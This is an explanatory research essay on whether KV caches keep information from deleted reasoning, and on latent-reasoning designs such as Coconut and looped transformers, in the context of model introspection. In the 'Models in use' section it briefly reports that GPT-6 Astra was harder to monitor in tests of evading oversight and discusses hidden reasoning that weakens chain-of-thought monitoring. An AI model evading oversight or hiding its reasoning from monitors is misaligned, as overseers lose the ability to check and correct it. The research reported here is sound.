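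In one example, Qwen3-32B had to add up the tenth terms of all integer arithmetic sequences that start at 4 and include both 24 and 34. Its first summary recorded that the common difference $d$ is positive and divides both 20 and 30, which leaves 1, 2, 5 and 10. The deleted block contained the working behind this summary.

Deleting the blocks lowers this model's accuracy only slightly. The model scored 72.6% on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 74.1% for a version trained on the same reasoning without summaries.

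### Rebuilding only the summary's cache

Kontonis and colleagues then tested whether the summaries' cached states matter. They ran the same trained version of Qwen3-8B on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME in two ways. In one, they kept each summary's original keys and values. In the other, they discarded the cache after each summary and recomputed it from the question and the summaries, without the blocks.

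| Summary's cache | What the model could attend to when computing it | Runs per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | the question, earlier summaries and the block | 64 | 66.1% |
| rebuilt | the question and earlier summaries | 8 | 50.8% |

A rebuild leaves the summary's words unchanged, so the 15.3-point drop must start with the difference in cached states. The model then writes different blocks from those states, so the drop can also include errors that build up over several rebuilds.

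The second figure is less precise because it comes from fewer runs, but that doesn't explain the gap. The standard error from random sampling is at most 3.2 points with 240 answers and at most 1.1 with 1,920. The small number of problems limits the comparison more. *AbridgeKV* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 95% margin of error of about 5 points either way for a similar comparison on 30 problems. The gap could therefore be quite different in size on other problems, though it is unlikely to be zero.

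Some of the drop may also come from the model's unfamiliarity with rebuilt caches. The researchers trained it with the blocks hidden and the summaries' original caches in place, so it had never had to continue from a rebuilt cache. A model trained with rebuilt caches might learn to put more of the information it needs into the summary's words.

*Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss in models without any such training. The researchers used histories that contained facts and later updates. In one example, the original facts are that Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, and that Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then makes Stanton the creator. The researchers hid the original record that Mignola created Abe Sapien and asked who employed the character's creator according to the earlier facts. The visible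 text still included "Dark Horse Comics" but no longer linked Abe Sapien to Mignola.

They compared three ways of treating the text after the hidden record, using 600 historical questions for each model. They kept the text's states, kept the states but shifted them to close the gap in positions, or recomputed them with the record hidden.

| Model | States kept | States kept and shifted | States rebuilt |
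|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0% | 74.0% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80.2% | 81.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.3% | 82.2% | 44.8% |

The shift made almost no difference, so a change of position can't explain the loss. The loss is also unlikely to come from rebuilt states being unfamiliar, because these models normally compute their caches from text they can attend to. But for questions about current facts, rebuilding the states raised accuracy from 86.3% to 93.7% in Qwen3-4B and from 84.2% to 95.7% in Qwen3-32B. The original states seem to have preserved the old link, which helped with questions about the past but interfered with questions about the present.

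### A passcode missing from the summaries

To find out what a summary's cache can contain, Kontonis and colleagues inserted a random five-digit passcode into one block of existing reasoning. The summaries' words were unrelated to the passcode. They ran the model over the text, hiding each block after its summary as usual, and trained a small neural network to predict the digits from the keys and values of a single summary. They tested the small network only on passcodes that were not in its training data.

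| Summary examined | Digits recovered, Qwen3-8B | Digits recovered, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| the one before the passcode (control) | 10% | 10% |
| the one for the block with the passcode | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| the next one, which could not attend to that block | 26.7% | 23.0% |

Guessing would get each digit right 10% of the time. The information in the next summary must have passed through the cached states of the previous one. The reported accuracies are for single digits. If errors on the five digits were independent, an accuracy of 65.2% per digit would get the whole passcode right about 12% of the time, and 26.7% would get it right about once in 700 attempts.

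The researchers tested the probe at the fourth layer and the last. In the next summary, its accuracy at the fourth layer was close to chance, at 10.8% for the smaller model and 12.8% for the larger. At the last layer it was 26.5% and 22.4%. The reach rule helps to explain this difference, because information needs at least two attention steps, in successively higher layers, to get from the deleted block to the next summary. At the last layer, where the probe did best, the model has the least computation left in which to use that information.

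A small four-layer transformer showed the same leakage. The signal weakened with distance but was still above chance seven blocks later. During training, leakage stayed roughly constant while task accuracy rose from 77% to 95%. Kontonis and colleagues conclude that the leakage comes from the architecture and that the model doesn't need to learn it.

The probe shows that a summary's cached states can contain details of a deleted block that the summary's text leaves out. It doesn't identify the information behind the 15-point drop, because the passcode was useless for solving the mathematics problems.

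### What the remaining text leaves open

Kocakir and Ugurdag write that the KV cache "contains no information beyond the tokens it was computed from". That is right if those tokens include the deleted ones. Let $P$ be the question, $T$ the deleted block, $M$ the words of the summary and $C$ the summary's keys and values. With fixed weights, and $H$ again standing for uncertainty in bits,

$$H(C\mid P,T,M)=0,\qquad H(C\mid P,M)>0$$

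The first statement is the recomputation argument. The second holds whenever two different blocks could have come before the same summary and left different states. In the sequence problem, for example, the model might have tried negative differences and ruled them out, or assumed from the start that $d$ was positive, and written the same summary either way. Someone with only the question, the summary and the model's weights could not tell which block the model had written, but the kept cache might contain evidence of it.

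This also means that deleting a passage doesn't remove all of its influence. *KVEraser* (2026) describes the cache of the text after a deleted passage as "contaminated by the erased span". To remove the influence exactly, a server has to recompute everything after the deletion.

### Stored information that the model rarely reads

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, separated storage from use by leaving the cache unchanged and training only the computation that reads it. Their prompts listed the contents of several boxes, such as "Box F has the needle", followed by an instruction to swap the contents of two boxes. They then hid the list and asked what one of the boxes contained. The model could still attend to the swap instruction, which named the boxes but not the items, and whose keys and values had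 been computed while the list was visible.

The ordinary models gave the right item in at most 6% of cases. The researchers then trained an adapter that was active only while the model processed the question and wrote the answer, so it could not change the stored keys and values. This raised accuracy to between 75% and 100% across three models. Training on the same examples with the list visible left accuracy at 25% or below when the researchers hid the list. The cache therefore contained usable information about the items, but the ordinary models could seldom use it to answer.

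The ordinary models did use the stored record for something else, which was finding the right value in the visible text. In a version with code, Llama 3.1 8B was given the values $b=18$ and $c=20$ and the instruction `a = b + 1`, so the right answer was 19. The researchers replaced the instruction's keys and values with those from `a = c + 1`. The model then answered 21 in 64.2% of cases, compared with 0.8% without the replacement. It never answered 21 when they also hid the line with $c=20$, so the number itself came from the visible text.

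When the researchers hid all the values and inserted a cached instruction computed with $b=22$, the ordinary model gave the matching answer, 23, in 11.7% of cases, and trained readers gave it in 47% to 51%. The trained readers took the value from the cached entry for the variable's name, mostly in layers 12 to 15 of 32. The ordinary model used this same place to determine where to attend.

Wu and Shomali acknowledge that the trained reader might compute the answer from other stored information instead of looking it up. Readers trained on numbers from 10 to 25 also did poorly on numbers from 30 to 45, getting only 3% to 17% right. But the method also worked on short stories in which someone moves an object. When only the sentence about the move was visible, the ordinary model correctly said where the object had been at the beginning in 4% of cases, and the trained readers did so in at least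 97%.

Ordinary models sometimes answer from a later cached state. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, found that models from four families had already stored their conclusion from a prompt field at later positions. The field's keys and values accounted for less than 1% of the decision. Cai and Cai (2026), in *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, gave models the statements "register S is online" and "M mirrors S", removed the first from the cache and asked about M. They then repeated the test with "offline" in the removed statement. In all 99 cases where changing that word changed Qwen3-8B's answer, the answer matched the removed value.

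The models' success depended heavily on the wording and on how much they had to recover. Cai and Cai tried 16 ways of phrasing the second statement. A simple probe recovered the removed value at least 99% of the time for every phrasing, while the models' own accuracy ranged from 39% to 98%. Qwen3-8B was right in 93.4% of cases when there were two possible values, but did no better than chance with four, and it never recovered a three-digit number in 192 attempts. Probes still identified the right value almost perfectly when there were four or eight possible values.

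In real dialogues, Cai and Cai found no sign that later turns preserved a removed fact in a form the model could use. They also examined 247 records of a model using search tools. After they removed the tool output where the answer first appeared, the model could still give the answer in 242 records, but in 232 of the 247 the answer also appeared elsewhere in the text. Good performance after a deletion is therefore weak evidence that the remaining cache preserved the answer, unless researchers check for such copies.

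### Keeping only the most recent states

A sliding window deletes text without writing a summary. The cache holds a fixed number of positions, and each new token pushes out the oldest one. *Thinking Outside the Box* tests this with a 512-position window and a text that has a secret code near the beginning. After some unrelated filler, the prompt asks for the code, and the model's answer is whichever of four candidates it gives the highest probability, so chance is 25%. Once the code was outside the last 512 tokens, recomputing those tokens as a new text gave accuracy near chance, but keeping their original cached states gave much higher accuracy in some models.

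| Model | Code's entry just gone | Code ten tokens outside the window | Code and its explanation far apart, both gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | near chance | near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | near chance | near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 56% | near chance |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 89% | 39.9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 96% | 62.9% |

The first column is a weak test of retention. The code's entry disappeared only as the model reached the end of the question, so the model could have looked the code up while processing the question's earlier words. In the last column, the code had left the window before the question began. An earlier sentence had said that the code would follow a certain marker, with at least 512 tokens of filler between that sentence and the code. A correct answer therefore required the model to pass information forward through intermediate states.

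Mistral 7B and Muse Glimmer, a recent Meta model, both use sliding-window attention, according to their published designs. Training with such a window may teach a model to pass information forward before it leaves the window, but the five models also differ in size and many other ways.

### Asking about deleted reasoning

Suppose a user asks the model that solved the sequence problem whether it ever considered negative differences. If the server rebuilt the cache from the summaries, the model can only guess or infer the answer from the summaries' text. If the server kept the original cache, traces of the deleted block may also affect the answer.

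Deletion also makes it possible to use the measure $D$ from the planned-rhyme test without an experimenter altering a state, because two different histories can leave the same visible words but different caches. The model might then have access to information about its past that nobody could work out from the remaining text and the weights, although a developer with a full log could still reconstruct it.

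But when a model reports that it tried negative differences, it is recalling something it wrote. The report is still output-mediated, even though the text is gone, because its link to the earlier reasoning passes through that text. The passcode and the secret code were also text, so these experiments don't test whether a summary's cache preserves thoughts the model never wrote down, such as a rhyme it considered but didn't use.

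The kind of summary also affects what a model can report about deleted reasoning. Coding agents usually rewrite their history as text once it reaches roughly 250,000 to a million tokens, according to Cai and colleagues. If the system processes that summary as new text, the agent's later account of the deleted work can draw only on the summary and any other text that remains. Cai and colleagues' own method instead replaces each block of 512 tokens with the keys and values of "pause tokens", which don't correspond to any words. On 446 competition problems, a model with a quarter of the usual cache scored 43.0%, compared with 43.8% for one with a full cache. If such a model correctly described a detail that appeared only in a compressed block, it must have used the cache or guessed.

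All these studies measure task performance or what a probe can decode, not a model's reports on its own reasoning. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, measured self-reports, but about altered activations rather than deleted text. When eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters reported whether their computation had been altered, their reports scored 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes that Ferrara trained on two of the models detected the alterations with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. A model trained to report such alterations was almost perfect on new ones, so here too the information was available before the model could report it.

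The sequence problem could be used to test whether a model's report depends on deleted reasoning. Researchers could write two reasoning blocks of equal length, only one of which tries negative differences, and follow each with the same summary. They would then remove the block and ask the model whether it had tried negative differences. If the summary's cache were rebuilt without the block, the probability of "yes" would be the same for both, apart from rounding. If the original cache were kept and "yes" were more likely after the block that tried negative differences, the report would depend on states left over from the deleted reasoning.

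## Models that pass hidden states forward instead of words

Some newer models carry part of their reasoning forward without putting it into words. In an ordinary transformer, only the sampled token is passed from the last layer back to the first. The newer models instead pass back a hidden state, either to the next position or to an earlier layer at the same position.

### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". After the question, a marker switches the model into a latent mode. In this mode the model samples nothing, and the final state at one position becomes the starting vector at the next:

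$$\text{word: } h_t^{L}\rightarrow p\rightarrow x_{t+1}\rightarrow h_{t+1}^{0}\qquad\qquad \text{latent: } h_{t+1}^{0}=h_t^{L}$$

Hao and colleagues call each returned vector a continuous thought. After a fixed number of them, a second marker switches the model back to words. Some later models pass the state through a small learned function before feeding it back. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes another method, CODI, which trains a model to match the hidden states of a second model that writes out its reasoning.

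Coconut's training starts with written solutions. It replaces the first written step with thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on. The loss is computed only on the text that comes after the thoughts, so a thought need not encode the step it replaced.

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in several ways and compared how accurately the resulting models solved grade-school maths problems (GSM8k) and two sets of logic puzzles.

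| Training | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| written reasoning | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| answer only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| same stages, with pause tokens for thoughts | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| same stages, with nothing for thoughts | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |

Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points on ProsQA, which requires finding a path through a network of statements. The gain seems to come almost entirely from the staged training, because the model did about as well with pause tokens in place of the hidden states. A pause token is the same input every time, so it can't bring a result back to the first layer. On GSM8k, Coconut did worse than written reasoning but 10 points better than pause tokens. That 10-point difference is the best evidence in these results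 that the content of the hidden states matters.

### Whether the model relies on the thoughts

To see what a thought contains, Hao and colleagues made the model return to words early and measured the probability it gave to each concept it could name next. In one ProsQA puzzle, four made-up categories could follow from the starting point. After one thought, the model gave the highest probability, 33%, to "lempus". After two, it gave 87% to "rorpus", which can be reached only through a different first step, "grimpus". They conclude that a thought can represent several reasoning paths at once, as in a breadth-first search, whereas sampling a word would have committed the model to one.

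An ordinary model also spreads its probability over several next words, so the spread alone doesn't show that the model is searching. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), a causal and geometric study of Coconut and CODI, makes this point more generally in its title. To find out whether a model relies on its thoughts, researchers have to change them. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) alters Coconut's thoughts and, separately, the tokens of written reasoning, to compare the effects.

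*The Weight of Silence* (2026) tests the common assumption that latent thoughts are a scratchpad the model uses as it works. Its causal experiments on chess suggest that the model's performance comes from its trained weights rather than the scratchpad. The ProsQA results point the same way, since a model trained in stages did nearly as well with no latent thoughts. If a model like this explained its solution correctly, it might have worked the explanation out again from the question.

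### Recurrent depth

The other design repeats layers at a single position. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model of this kind, Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. It has three parts: a prelude $P$ of two layers, a core $R$ of four layers that runs $r$ times, and a coda $C$ of two layers that produces the probabilities:

$$e=P(x),\qquad s_0\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),\qquad s_i=R(e,s_{i-1}),\qquad p=C(s_r)$$

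The core starts from a random state $s_0$ and receives the processed input $e$ on every pass. With 32 passes, the eight layers provide the computation of $2+4\times32+2=132$ layers. The model then samples a token as usual, so it can still write out its reasoning. According to *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), repeating layers does not lengthen the sequence the model has to process, whereas each Coconut thought takes up a position.

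Huginn depends on its loops. When it wrote out its steps on GSM8k, it solved no problems with one pass and 42.1% with 32, by the more lenient of two scoring methods. An early version scored 10.2% with 32 passes, while a twin model without the loop scored 2.2% after the same amount of training. But a model with a loop may not use it. In one failed training run, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous pass, and extra passes made no difference.

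### Which earlier states can re-enter

In Coconut, the final state at position 1 enters layer 1 at position 2. Every lower layer at position 1 contributed to that state, so all of them can influence every layer at later positions. This removes the limit set by the reach rule. The next position also gets the information the model uses to calculate its final probabilities, because that information is in the final state, which an ordinary cache never contains.

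Recurrent depth may do the same, depending on how the model stores its cache. Looped models normally keep separate keys and values for each pass, according to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), so the core's layers can process an earlier result again only on a later pass. If each pass counts as a new set of layers, information still moves only upward.

Geiping and colleagues also tried letting the passes share cache entries, which allows early passes at one position to read the results of later passes at the previous position. Suppose the cache has room for four passes and the model makes 32. Pass 5 overwrites pass 1's entry, pass 6 overwrites pass 2's, and so on, until only the entries from passes 29 to 32 remain. At the next position, the first pass reads the first slot, which now holds the entry from pass 29. Sharing did not lower the model's score on a conversation benchmark. In another variation,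 they started the core from the last state of the previous position instead of a random one, and the model needed one or two fewer passes to settle on a prediction.

The table compares an ordinary three-layer model, a three-layer Coconut model, and a looped model whose one-layer core runs three times.

| Design | State at position 1 | Where it can first enter at position 2 without a sampled token |
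|---|---|---|
| ordinary transformer | after layer 3 | nowhere |
| Coconut, in latent mode | after layer 3 | layer 1 |
| looped, separate cache for each pass | after pass 2 | pass 3 |
| looped, one shared cache entry | after pass 2 | pass 1 |
| looped, core starts from the previous position's state | after pass 3 | pass 1 |

In the looped designs, only the sampled token enters the prelude. In Coconut's latent mode, no token enters at all.

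The random starting state also gives Huginn a source of randomness that an ordinary transformer lacks. A looped model could in principle use it to pick a secret number without writing anything, but Geiping and colleagues designed the loop to settle on the same result wherever it starts, which would tend to erase the choice. Coconut's thoughts involve no randomness, so they could not hold a random choice.

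### Models in use

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose launch Axios covered in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), is the best-known deployed model that may use recurrent depth. Shortly before the launch, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported the technique, relying on an anonymous source, according to Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the report, but said that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (2026) adds that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. On 5 December, draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*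 (2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. It is less clear that looping is the cause. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka argues that stronger models need less written reasoning because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, according to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, 华尔街见闻's Chinese translation of his article. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps.

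Raschka's article also discusses two smaller looped models, the open-weight Nanbeige4.2-3B and ByteDance's Ouro. The Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026, and 新浪网's *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026) also links that model to a looped transformer. None of this coverage describes a deployed model that uses Coconut's method.

### Re-entry and output are different properties

In an ordinary transformer, a sampled token is the model's output and also re-enters the first layer as input. "The model read its own output" and "an earlier result re-entered at the first layer" therefore usually describe the same event. The last token of a conversation is an exception, because the model computes nothing after it and the token never re-enters. A continuous thought is another exception, because it re-enters without being sampled or written.

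A report based on a thought is therefore not output-mediated and meets the internality criterion, at least until the report's first words become part of the input.

A token differs from a thought because it keeps only one entry from a shared vocabulary and discards everything else, and anyone who knows the language can read it. Without this difference, one could argue that a thought is also an output, since a single matrix would turn it into word probabilities. The random draw can't be what makes a token an output, because at temperature 0 a token is also a fixed function of the final state.

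The difference between passing forward a hidden state and passing forward a word can be small. When Hao and colleagues applied the readout to the first thought in a maths problem, the result often matched an intermediate value in the calculation. If a thought only represented the number 9, consulting it would be much like consulting a written note. A self-report based on that thought would meet the internality criterion, but without the richer view of the model's own processing that people may expect from direct access.

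Whether such a report shows privileged access depends on what information the third party has. The table compares an accurate report based on thoughts with one based on hidden written reasoning.

| Does the model have an advantage over someone with… | Continuous thoughts | Hidden written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| only the visible conversation? | yes | yes |
| the conversation and the weights? | only in computation | yes, because the random draws can't be repeated |
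| the conversation, the weights and a record of the thoughts or hidden text? | only if the readout misses something the model can report | no |

The middle row is surprising because hidden text can give the model a firmer advantage over an outsider with the weights, even though it fails the internality criterion. The text records the results of random sampling, which the outsider cannot reproduce. Coconut's thoughts meet the criterion, but the outsider can recompute them exactly by running the model on the question. Unaltered thoughts would also fail a strict reading of Singh and colleagues' privileged-access condition. A report on either hidden text or Coconut's thoughts could qualify under Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight definition.

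### Testing self-reports

No known study has asked a model with continuous thoughts what those thoughts contained. The closest work on looped models is *Loop as a Bridge* (2026), which tests whether looping brings what a model writes about its answers closer to what its internal states represent. Looped transformers checked their own answers in words, and the researchers compared the accuracy of these checks with that of probes reading the models' states after different numbers of passes. They say the findings "challenge our idealized view" of such models' capacity for introspection. But a model could check an answer by solving the problem again, so an accurate check would not show that it can report how it reached the answer.

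Coconut would allow a cleaner test, because an experimenter can replace a thought without changing any words. Suppose the first thought in a maths problem decodes to 9. The experimenter could replace it with a thought from another problem that decodes to 12, leave the question and its cached keys and values unchanged, and ask the model for its first intermediate result. A model that recomputed the step from the question would answer 9. If the swap made "12" more likely, that would show the answer depends on the vector that was fed back.

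The experimenter would also have to check whether the swap changed the solution. If the model reported 12 but still gave the original final answer, it would have reported the thought without relying on it to solve the problem. If the final answer changed but the model still reported 9, it would have used the thought but described a different calculation from the one it performed, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with 36 + 59. GPT-2 trained only to solve puzzles could not answer questions about its reasoning, so the test would require a model that has learned both to reason with continuous thoughts and to hold a conversation.
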